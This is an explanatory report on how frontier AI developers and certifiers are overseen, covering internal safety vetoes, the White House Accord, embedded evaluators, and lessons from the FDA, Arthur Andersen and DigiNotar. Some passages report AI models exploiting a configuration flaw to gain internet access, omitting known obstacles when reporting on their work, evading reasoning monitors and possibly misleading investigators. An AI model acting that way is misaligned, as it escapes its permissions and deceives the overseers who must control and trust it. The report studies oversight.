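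Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended merging research and safety, arguing that it would give safety engineers an earlier say in development and launch decisions. He has a point, since a tester who first sees a model in its final week can do little except delay it. But Glaese is now responsible both for research progress and for the people whose findings may delay it. A safety head with a separate route to the Safety and Security Committee would keep most of the benefit Chen describes and have less reason to compromise.

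### When the company also writes the standard

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of any model with "Critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. The company had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold.

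In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese says that during these pauses people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the training runs met the new requirements. Blocking work by default is better than letting it continue until somebody objects, because a reviewer who is too busy or timid to act then causes a delay rather than an accident.

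On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was Critical. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it to customers two days later, with stronger safeguards. The safeguards may well have been adequate, but OpenAI had specified them, judged them and sold the model within about two weeks of announcing the rewrite. An officer whose veto no one could override would have had the same difficulty, because she can only hold a model to the standard in force on the day she signs.

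### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The table compares OpenAI's arrangements with those of two rivals, as set out in documents that the three companies published between 2023 and 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Safety staff |
| Who decides | The chief executive or his delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate" governance bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council |
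| Who can overrule them | The Safety and Security Committee or the board | The board | Google's management |
| Who can dismiss the decider | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints | The board, most of whose members a trust would eventually choose | Google's management, which answers to Alphabet's board |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest counterpart to Fenwick's chief safety officer. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer approved training and release decisions, received reports of breaches and told the board about serious ones. But the policy gave the officer no fixed term and did not require a reason for dismissal. Being a co-founder of Anthropic probably protected Jared Kaplan, who held the post in 2025, more than the policy did. A successor hired from outside would lack that protection.

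Anthropic gave the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who own no shares in the company, the power to elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees can therefore change who supervises the chief executive, but they do not sign off models. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so investors who might resent losing money over a refusal to sign off a model could weaken the Trust, which was meant to resist pressure from them.

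In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell short of what a model's capabilities required. Semafor reported that under version 3.0, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports about the company's models. The 2025 policy let the board approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without needing the Trust's consent.

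The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. OpenAI has a similar escape clause. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. A safety officer can check those conditions. It is harder to judge from outside whether a company has a "significant lead", and a company is least likely to have one when competition is fierce and the pressure to release is greatest. The change could leave Anthropic's officer with the same title and sign-off role but fewer grounds for refusing.

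Google DeepMind's published rules give the least detail about who decides. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework left approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gave examples, including an AGI Safety Council led by the co-founder Shane Legg. It did not specify which body would decide on a particular model, or what would happen if two of them disagreed. No outside trust or foundation chooses the directors. DeepMind spent years trying to negotiate more legal independence from Google, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without a deal. Google could easily state who signs off, even if, as it could reasonably argue, a large company with established compliance departments needs fewer special bodies.

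### A lawful decision that failed

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Four of the board's six members made the decision; the other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the business, so shareholders could not outvote it, and on paper its members had more freedom to act than most directors of large technology companies.

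Their decision lasted five days. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, offered to employ both men and anyone who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

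The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. So the directors had the legal power to remove him, but they lacked the support of the people they needed to run the company. They made this worse by giving the staff only a vague explanation. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

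WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal arose from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The release of a particular model was not in dispute. Some of the distrust concerned information. The board had no chance to veto ChatGPT's launch if, as Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said, it learned of the launch from Twitter.

Refusing to release a model is also a smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive. If Fenwick's officer delays a launch by six weeks to fix a fault, few engineers will resign. But if the chief executive launches anyway, the board's last resort is to dismiss him. He has little reason to obey the officer if everyone expects the staff and investors to bring him back. A board could prepare for this by agreeing on an interim successor, explaining to employees early why the veto exists, and keeping written evidence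 to show them.

The four directors may have acted hastily in 2023, and the employees may have provided a useful check on them. But that check depended on the staff's loyalty and the value of their shares, so it would work just as well against a board that was right.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

In late September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. On 20 September, a research model in training had exploited a configuration flaw to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

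OpenAI has not named the person or body that stopped the release. In November, it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards. The post also says that determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That sounds looser than the 2025 framework, under which the group receives a report on every covered model.

Formally, the decision belonged to Altman or his delegate, acting on the group's advice. The Safety and Security Committee could instead have ordered it, or a research executive might have decided not to put the model forward. If the committee overruled an executive who wanted to launch, the 2025 undertakings have worked as the attorneys general intended. If Altman agreed with his testers, the case is little evidence of what would happen if he disagreed. He also had good commercial reasons for caution, since politicians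 were already asking questions about the Hugging Face attack.

After the refusal, OpenAI approved and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, reviews its system card, the safety document that OpenAI publishes with a model. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public that met the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. Somebody judged these findings acceptable, but in the passages thezvi quotes, the card attributes the risk ratings only to "we".

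OpenAI may have reasons to keep names private, such as protecting staff from threats or from blame for a collective judgement. It could still name the body without naming individuals. For example, it could state that the Safety Advisory Group had recommended against release and that leadership had agreed. This would endanger nobody and would let outsiders compare the decision with the framework.

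OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes a further check during training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration and is still writing the rules. The proposal would create a sign-off only if someone can reject a weak safety case and stop the run. ITHome reports that a new "control room" can already halt the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI still has to decide who may give the order and whether that person needs anyone else's permission.

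### The White House Accord

Companies have also accepted some checks from outside. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems.
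- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal and external reviewers, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The fourth layer could help someone like Fenwick's chief safety officer, because it lets her findings reach directors without going through the chief executive. Delaware's terms for OpenAI go further than the Accord by explicitly letting a committee halt a release. Under the Accord, a committee ensures "remediation", which it might do by stopping a launch or by accepting a promise to fix the fault later.

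The Accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Any signatory can therefore stop complying, though doing so would cause it some embarrassment, and Trump could drop his support just as easily. According to the Accord's text, it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Until Congress or a state does so, only a company's own board can make them binding within that company.

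Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, so the audited companies will have a large part in deciding what counts as an audit.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the Accord for requiring independent assessments without defining who is qualified to conduct them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both meet this commitment with audits of very different quality.

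Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so a rule requiring accreditation would send customers to firms like hers. It might also exclude research groups that know far more about frontier models but have never sought accreditation. Her description of the gap is still accurate, and Business Standard's account supports it. She also accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to judge a whole system. A sensible definition would therefore require audit teams to have both kinds of skill and, like California's AB 1405, bar auditors from evaluating their own work, without making one industry's credential compulsory.

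### Evaluators inside the building

Anthropic and OpenAI made a stronger promise before the Accord. On 12 September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These were public statements by chief executives, so each company can withdraw or quietly weaken its pledge without anyone's permission.

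On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will carry out two assessments of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. ITPro reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That makes its role closer to consultancy than to audit, although it will also publish findings.

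The published terms for Apollo are the most detailed. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

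These are reasonable terms for publication, but they give less access than an employee has. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which reproduces an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who believes a manager has hidden a test result is unlikely to report it under those conditions.

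OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A first attempt deserves some patience, and thezvi welcomes both the programme and the choice of partners. But he points out that OpenAI tied the programme to the Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, so the company seems to be retreating from that pledge.

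The assessors can examine and publish, but OpenAI still decides whether a training run continues. OpenAI can also let an agreement expire, so a four-month contract puts the assessors under the same pressure as any auditor that hopes to be rehired. Longer agreements, which OpenAI could end early only for a published reason, would reduce that pressure.

### How to judge whether an internal veto is real

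Journalists, investors, regulators and other outsiders can test a company's claim that someone inside it can stop a model. The four checks below use OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as an example because its powers are among the best documented.

1. **Find the written scope.** It should name the person or body, list the decisions covered, including training and internal use as well as public release, and state that work stops until they approve. It should also say who can overrule them. Delaware's terms let the committee halt a release, which is unusually clear, but a power to halt differs from a rule that nothing proceeds without approval. If the committee is slow or does not hear about a model, the release goes ahead.
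2. **Find out who can remove the holder.** A fixed term, dismissal only for stated causes, and a vote by people who do not answer to the chief executive all help. So does pay that does not depend on the launch. The committee's members are directors of the Foundation and do not work for Altman. Their protection would be stronger if fewer of their colleagues also sat on the company's board.
3. **Trace the information.** The holder needs the right to see raw test results, commission new tests and speak to staff alone, with a budget that the research department does not control. Kolter can attend the company's board meetings, and his committee can demand reports. Most of the evidence still comes from OpenAI's own testers, who report to the vice president of research and safety, so the new embedded assessors should be able to brief the committee without going through her.
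4. **Ask for a record of refusals.** The company should publish how often the holder refused, delayed or attached conditions to a release, and how often someone overruled the holder. An unbroken run of approvals proves little when it is short. If a strict reviewer would refuse one release in ten, there is still a 28% chance that she would approve 12 in a row, and it takes 29 approvals before that chance falls below 5%. Delays and conditions therefore need to count as well, since developers often fix a fault before anyone formally refuses. OpenAI publishes no such record for the committee. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in 2025 whether it had ever halted a release, he declined to say, because its proceedings are confidential.

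## How trust supports a certifier's authority and what happens when it goes

A certifier can have all the legal power it needs and still find that nobody relies on its certificates. Suppose a new statute forbids Fenwick to sell a model without Bexley's approval. The statute cannot make a hospital believe that an approved model is safe. If the hospital doubts Bexley, it may repeat the tests itself, demand a larger warranty or buy nothing. Fenwick would still have to pay for the certificate, even if its customers gave it no weight.

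A research group with no legal role can still influence developers. If an insurer cuts its premiums by a fifth for models the group has examined, developers will ask the group for an examination. But the group cannot stop a developer that would rather pay the full premium from releasing a model.

Acceptance can also disappear much faster than legal standing. A government usually has to give Bexley reasons and hear its reply before ending its designation, while a hospital can stop relying on Bexley immediately, without telling anyone.

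### What reputation adds to a legal veto

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has both kinds of authority. No company may market a prescription drug in the United States until the agency has declared it safe and effective for its intended uses. In *Reputation and Power*, a draft introduction to his history of the agency, Daniel Carpenter (2007) argues that this veto gives the FDA influence far beyond drug approval, although it has fewer resources than most government agencies. The agency shapes how researchers around the world run clinical trials, and dozens of foreign regulators model themselves on it.

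Carpenter attributes much of this power to a reputation that inspires both praise and fear. The public sees the FDA as a scientifically sound agency that protects patients, and Carpenter says in Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010) that people believe it generally "gets it right". A politician who wants to weaken the agency therefore has to persuade voters who think it keeps them safe. Drug companies see it as something closer to a police force, so a company that expects a tough review has a reason to run a better trial before anyone orders it to.

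Daniel Carpenter's book *Reputation and Power* divides the FDA's reputation into four parts: whether people think the agency reaches the right decisions, has the technical skill, follows proper procedures and behaves morally. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, lists them in "Drug Kingpin", his critical review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. A hospital might admire the skill of Bexley's testers and still suspect that Bexley's partners are too friendly with Fenwick.

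Miller's main objection is that reputation can make a regulator too cautious. Patients, journalists and Congress will notice if the FDA approves a harmful drug, but when it delays a useful one, the people who would have benefited usually never find out. An official who wants to protect the agency's name, or her own career, therefore has a reason to delay. A private AI certifier would probably have a reason to be too lenient instead, because Fenwick would complain at once about a wrongful refusal, while a wrongful pass might stay hidden for years.

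Miller also describes a pilot from 1992 to 1994 in which the FDA paid Mitre, a nonprofit consultancy, to review five applications to supplement existing drug approvals. Mitre's recommendations matched the agency's conclusions every time. Five cases are too few to show that outsiders could replace the FDA's reviewers, but they suggest that an organisation can match some of the agency's judgements without its reputation or veto.

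### Trust and trustworthiness

A good reputation is useful to a certifier whether or not the certifier deserves it. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill therefore separates trust, which other people give or refuse, from trustworthiness, which depends on the certifier's own honesty, competence and reliability. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions of dollars that he stole, and some parents refused to trust a measles vaccine that was much safer than the disease.

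Opinion polls can measure trust fairly easily, but trustworthiness is much harder to measure, partly because, as O'Neill points out, untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. One party's trust in a certifier is also not good evidence to another that the certifier is trustworthy. If 50 hospitals accept Bexley's certificates, they may have copied one another, so the number accepting them should not do much to reassure a fifty-first.

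On this view, Bexley should give people evidence that helps them decide whether to trust it, including evidence that might count against it, rather than aim to be trusted. O'Neill argues that audit and other forms of accountability should both give people a reason to behave well and give non-experts something they can use. She thinks many systems fail at the second. Patients sign consent forms they cannot understand, and school league tables are easy to read only because they treat very different exams as equivalent.

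AI certificates could fail in the same two ways. A 300-page technical report would be useless to most hospital managers, and a badge with the word "safe" would leave out what they need to know. A better summary would state the version of the model, the dangers Bexley tested for, the material Fenwick withheld and the result that would have led to a refusal. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning.

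O'Neill also observes that public trust fell during decades when governments demanded more and more accountability. She takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the remedy. By her own argument, though, the polls cannot show whether the institutions became less trustworthy. Some institutions may have improved while people learned more about their faults.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the value of a certificate to someone who relies on it:

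P(safe | pass) = P(pass | safe) × P(safe) ÷ P(pass)

Here P(safe) is the hospital's estimate, before it sees a certificate, of the probability that a system is safe, and P(pass) is the share of all systems the certifier passes. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 systems are safe. The table compares three certifiers that each examine all 1,000.

| Certifier | Safe systems passed | Unsafe systems passed | Chance that a certified system is safe |
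|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: passes 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones | 760 | 20 | 760 of 780, or about 97% |
| Lenient: passes 95% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones | 760 | 120 | 760 of 880, or about 86% |
| Passes everything | 800 | 200 | 800 of 1,000, or 80% |

A pass from the third certifier leaves the hospital 80% confident, as it was before it saw a certificate, though Fenwick might still need that certificate to sell its model legally. A pass from the lenient certifier raises the hospital's confidence by only six percentage points, even though that certifier treats safe systems exactly as the strict one does. The value of a pass as evidence therefore depends heavily on how often the certifier refuses unsafe systems.

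Outsiders cannot tell from the pass rate whether a certifier is strict or lenient. The strict certifier passes 78% of systems and the lenient one 88%, but a strict certifier would also pass about 88% if its clients were unusually careful and 92% of their systems were safe.

A relying party usually doesn't know which kind of certifier it is dealing with. Suppose the hospital buys a system only if it is at least 95% confident the system is safe. It will accept Bexley's certificates as long as it thinks the chance that Bexley is the lenient kind is no more than 20%. If a rumour raises that figure to 25%, the hospital's confidence in a certified system falls to about 94%, and it stops buying. Bexley could lose all its customers with similar requirements this way, even if it is strict and most of them still think so.

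### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after overstating its profits. In March 2002, federal prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction of justice because its employees had destroyed documents about Enron.

The charge did not end Andersen's right to audit. On 14 March, the SEC (2002), the US securities regulator, announced that it would keep accepting Andersen's audits as long as the firm could give assurances about their quality. It also made it easier for clients to leave. A company whose audit was unfinished could file unaudited accounts on time, and would generally have 60 days to replace them with audited ones. For the next three months, Andersen could still legally audit, and the SEC left each client to decide whether an Andersen audit was still worth having.

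On 15 June, a jury in Houston found Andersen guilty. The SEC (2002) announced the same day that the firm would stop practising before it by 31 August unless the SEC chose another date. Andersen had little choice, because a conviction would be grounds for automatic suspension once the court entered it (Accountancy Age, *Andersen to cease audits by August*, 2002). The same article reported that the firm expected to surrender its state licences. Andersen was losing its legal standing at the same time as it was losing trust.

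According to *Public Accounting Firms*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, 1,085 public companies left Andersen for another auditor between October 2001 and December 2002. This was very unusual for large companies. GAO's *Accounting Firm Consolidation* (2003) surveyed 159 of them and found that half had used their current auditor for at least ten years, and that few had switched in the past decade apart from Andersen's former clients.

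The count does not show how many clients left because they no longer trusted Andersen's work. It includes companies that had to find another auditor after August. Others probably left because they expected the firm to collapse, and each departure made that fear more reasonable. A finance director who thought highly of her own Andersen team would still have needed another auditor if she believed the other clients were leaving, because if the firm collapsed, it could not audit next year's accounts.

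The Supreme Court unanimously reversed Arthur Andersen's conviction on 31 May 2005. The Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005) explains that the law against "corruptly" persuading people to withhold documents applied only to people conscious of wrongdoing, and that the trial judge had not made this clear to the jury. Oldham (2005), in *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen Conviction*, calls the grounds narrow and notes that the ruling left room for a new trial. The firm had already collapsed by then, and Oldham calls it the "late accounting firm".

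Andersen's victory in the Supreme Court could not restore its business, because its clients had hired other auditors, its staff had taken other jobs, and it had given up its audit practice. The Court also had not decided whether investors could rely on the firm's audits. A regulator that brings a criminal charge against an AI certifier should expect the charge to do much of its damage before trial, when nobody can know whether a conviction would survive an appeal.

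### DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch company, sold certificates used to verify the identity of websites. When someone opens their bank's site, their browser checks for such a certificate, which makes it harder for an impostor to pose as the bank. The browser accepts the certificate only if the browser's maker trusts the company that issued it or another company further up the chain of issuers.

In the summer of 2011, an attacker broke into DigiNotar and created false certificates for hundreds of websites, including Google and Skype. *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, cites an investigation suggesting that someone used them for almost two months to eavesdrop on email and web browsing in Iran. DigiNotar found some of the false certificates and cancelled them, but did not immediately warn its customers or the authorities.

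The first press reports appeared on 29 August. That week, Mozilla removed DigiNotar from the list of issuers its Firefox browser trusts. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gives three reasons. DigiNotar had known about some of the false certificates for six weeks without telling Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own website. It had not kept proper records of what the attacker issued, so nobody could list all the false certificates and block only those. People were also already using the false certificates in attacks. Google and Microsoft withdrew their trust too, and IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* concluded that DigiNotar's certificate business was effectively finished.

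DigiNotar also issued certificates for Dutch government services. Officials told Mozilla that the attacker had not reached those certificates, and Mozilla briefly continued to trust them at the government's request. The government then examined DigiNotar and withdrew its assurance, and Mozilla stopped trusting those certificates too.

The legal response took longer. The Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, supervised DigiNotar's "qualified" certificates, which people used for electronic signatures, but not its website certificates. OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September. According to OPTA's *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012), a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, and a week later judges rejected two requests for emergency relief from OPTA's decision. By then, the major browsers had been refusing DigiNotar's website certificates for weeks.

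A commenter on Mozilla's announcement accused Mozilla of acting as judge, jury and executioner, and of harming innocent website owners who had bought genuine certificates. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Firefox, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. He was right that waiting was dangerous, because the false certificates put everyone on the web at risk. His point about choice is weaker, because the other major browsers were making the same decision.

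Mozilla had treated Comodo, a larger issuer, much more gently earlier that year. Comodo had also issued false certificates, but it detected them, contained the problem and reported it immediately, so Mozilla blocked only those certificates. This suggests that admitting an error quickly can save a certifier. But Comodo's size may also explain the difference, since removing it would have disrupted many more websites, and some of Mozilla's readers suspected that it was too big to remove.

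DigiNotar's earlier audits illustrate O'Neill's warning about misplaced trust. The company's certificate-issuing servers were all on one network domain, and a single username and weak password gave access to all of them. DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee later argued that auditors had never objected to the shared domain. OPTA answered that an auditor's silence did not prove that the arrangement met an accepted standard.

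### AI evaluators with influence and no veto

METR and the UK AI Security Institute have no power to give or withhold binding approval, so their influence on developers depends almost entirely on people accepting their judgments. They have less protection than Andersen had, because no statute would support their authority if people stopped believing them.

Evaluators give outsiders a reason to believe them when they publish their methods. If METR explains how it set a task and scored the answers, a rival can repeat the work and look for mistakes. The British institute has gone further by releasing its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge their quality. If a test is too dangerous to publish, an evaluator can let a second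 laboratory repeat it in confidence, then publish whether the results agreed.

Trust also depends on candour about errors and limits, as the Comodo case suggests. METR's investigators admitted that the OpenAI model they used in the Hugging Face inquiry might have misled them. This admission makes their report less conclusive, but it should also make readers more willing to believe METR's findings when they carry no such warning. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge was blunter, telling reporters that the field was "using unproven and currently flawed tools" to make up for too little human time, according to The Next Web.

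Readers also pay attention to METR and the British institute because both have had access to things that other outsiders have not seen. But the companies control that access, so a reader of a mild report cannot tell whether the model was safe or the evaluator was protecting its chance of getting access again.

The two organisations also have different weaknesses. METR could lose its standing if several of its senior staff took jobs at a company they had just examined, or if a developer advertised "tested by METR" as though it meant "approved by METR" and nobody corrected it. The British institute is part of a government that may want AI companies to invest in the country. If a minister held back an alarming result until after a trade announcement, readers would wonder about every later reassuring result. Either organisation would also lose standing if an outside researcher quickly found a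 serious danger that its tests had missed, especially if it had claimed to test for that danger thoroughly.

Acceptance can lead to legal action. The EU's scientific panel can issue a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model that presents a concrete risk across the Union, which lets the Commission use its powers to investigate. If the panel's members trust METR's methods, a METR report could help persuade them to issue an alert. They would probably not read the same report from a discredited evaluator.

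### Whether reputation can discipline certifiers on its own

Andersen's case is good evidence that a certifier can lose its reputation, and then its business, for bad work. It is much weaker evidence that the threat of this loss prevents bad work, since Andersen had one of the most valuable reputations in accounting when it audited Enron. The case therefore gives only limited support to some people's argument that this threat makes close government supervision of certifiers unnecessary.

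Reputation works only if people can see failures. Enron's bankruptcy was public, and DigiNotar's false certificates became public after somebody noticed one. An unsafe AI system may do harm without anyone noticing its role, for example by giving some patients worse advice or by helping a criminal whom the police never catch. Suppose that only one unsafe system in 20 causes harm that investigators trace to its certificate. After issuing 100 certificates, about 14 of them to unsafe systems, the lenient certifier in the table would still have a 50% chance of having no publicly known failures, compared with 88% for the strict certifier. A clean record would thus be only modest evidence that a certifier was strict.

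Customers also need another certifier to move to. Websites that lost their DigiNotar certificates had other suppliers, and Mozilla (2011) told them to find one. Andersen's clients had fewer options. Of the 86 with assets above $5 billion, 85 moved to one of the four remaining large firms, which then audited companies with 99% of all public company sales, according to GAO. If one of those four had failed next, regulators would have had a strong reason to save it. A country with only two firms able to test frontier models would face the same problem sooner, and both firms would know that regulators had a strong reason to save them.

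A wide choice of certifiers doesn't help if the people choosing do not want rigour. BF Borgers, an American audit firm, went on attracting small companies until the SEC barred it in 2024. The browser makers were better placed to discipline DigiNotar, because they could reject its certificates on behalf of millions of users and did not depend on it for money. The closest equivalents in AI may be the cloud companies through which many customers reach a model, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop frontier models, invest in other developers, or both. Insurers and large public buyers such as health services have less leverage but fewer conflicts of interest.

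Defenders of reputation can reply that a public body could reveal failures without waiting for a disaster. Suppose a government laboratory retests a random 20 of a certifier's 100 certified systems, using tests that catch nine out of ten unsafe systems and never fail a safe one. The laboratory would have a 93% chance of finding at least one mistake by the lenient certifier, compared with a 50% chance through traced accidents. If it published the results, hospitals and insurers could compare certifiers directly.

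They would have to read those results carefully, because the laboratory would also have a 37% chance of finding at least one mistake by the strict certifier. Finding two or more would be far more informative, because the chance of that is 72% for the lenient certifier and 8% for the strict one. If customers abandoned every certifier after its first published error, they would often punish good ones, and certifiers would learn to hide their mistakes, as DigiNotar did. The public record should therefore show how many systems the laboratory re-tested, how serious each error was, and whether the certifier reported it first.

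Re-testing is a good way to deal with hidden failures, at least for dangers that a laboratory knows how to test for, but it doesn't solve the shortage of suppliers. If a re-test showed that the only firm able to examine frontier models for biological risks was lenient, Fenwick's customers would know not to trust the firm's certificates but would have no better examiner to use. A government could prepare for this by keeping enough specialists in its own laboratory to take over the most urgent examinations for a few months.

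## Restricting, suspending and withdrawing a certifier's authority

Suppose a government laboratory re-tests some of the systems Bexley certified and finds several that should have failed. The authority that designated Bexley has to decide whether to restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, and may have to defend that decision in court.

### From suspicion to a finding

An authority can learn of bad work from a complaint, the certifier's own admission or routine checks. Frequent routine checks can still miss a great deal, as the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) checks on Boeing did. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), from the US transport department's Office of Inspector General, counted more than 300 FAA audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when the rules required 54. But inspectors largely chose what to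 audit, and a senior official said that new inspectors tended to pick processes they already knew. Inspectors seldom came unannounced or outside the first shift on weekdays. The two aircraft models the report covers have more than 6,800 final-assembly processes between them, and the FAA had no full record of which ones its inspectors had checked.

An AI authority would repeat this mistake if it read 40 of Bexley's files on face recognition, which the authority's staff understand, and none on emotion recognition. It can avoid the problem by drawing files at random from everything Bexley has certified, which takes almost no extra work.

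Article 36(4) of the EU AI Act requires a national notifying authority to investigate without delay once it has "sufficient reason to consider" that a notified body no longer meets the requirements for designation or is failing in its duties. The authority does not need proof. A leaked file would be enough if it showed that Bexley's assessor had recorded tests on 4,000 faces while the laboratory's log showed only 400. The authority must also tell Bexley what the objections are and let it reply. Bexley might be able to show that the log covers only one of ten test days, but only if the authority has told it which file is in question, rather than just citing "concerns over quality".

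If the authority concludes that Bexley is failing, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. It must immediately inform the Commission and the other member states, and Bexley has 10 days to tell the developers concerned. But the article sets no deadline for the investigation, so a reluctant authority could keep it open for a long time.

Article 37 is meant for cases where a national authority is reluctant to act against a notified body. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies* reproduces the text, which has the Commission investigate, where necessary, when there are reasons to doubt a body's competence. The Commission can demand the national authority's information about the body. If it finds that Bexley does not meet the requirements, it asks the member state to correct this. If the state does not,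 the Commission may suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself.

The Commission would first have to submit its draft decision to a committee of national representatives, who can block it by a large enough majority. Bexley's home government could therefore ask other governments to help block it. Still, a national official who knows that the Commission can ask for the file has a reason to deal with the problem before the Commission steps in.

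### Choosing the sanction

Restriction makes sense when the problem affects only one kind of work. If Bexley's only expert on emotion recognition has left, the firm can lose that part of its designation and keep assessing face recognition. Suspension is better when the whole firm is affected but can recover, for example after a break-in that exposed clients' models. Withdrawal is for a certifier that has been dishonest, has failed to correct serious faults, or has no realistic prospect of becoming competent again.

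A suspension can easily become an unintended withdrawal if it puts the certifier out of business. If Bexley employs 40 people at an average cost of $150,000 a year, its staff cost $500,000 a month. With $1.5 million in the bank and no other income, it would run out of money after three months, and its best assessors would probably leave sooner. An authority that wants Bexley to survive should let it do other work during the suspension, or let it finish assessments supervised by a public specialist.

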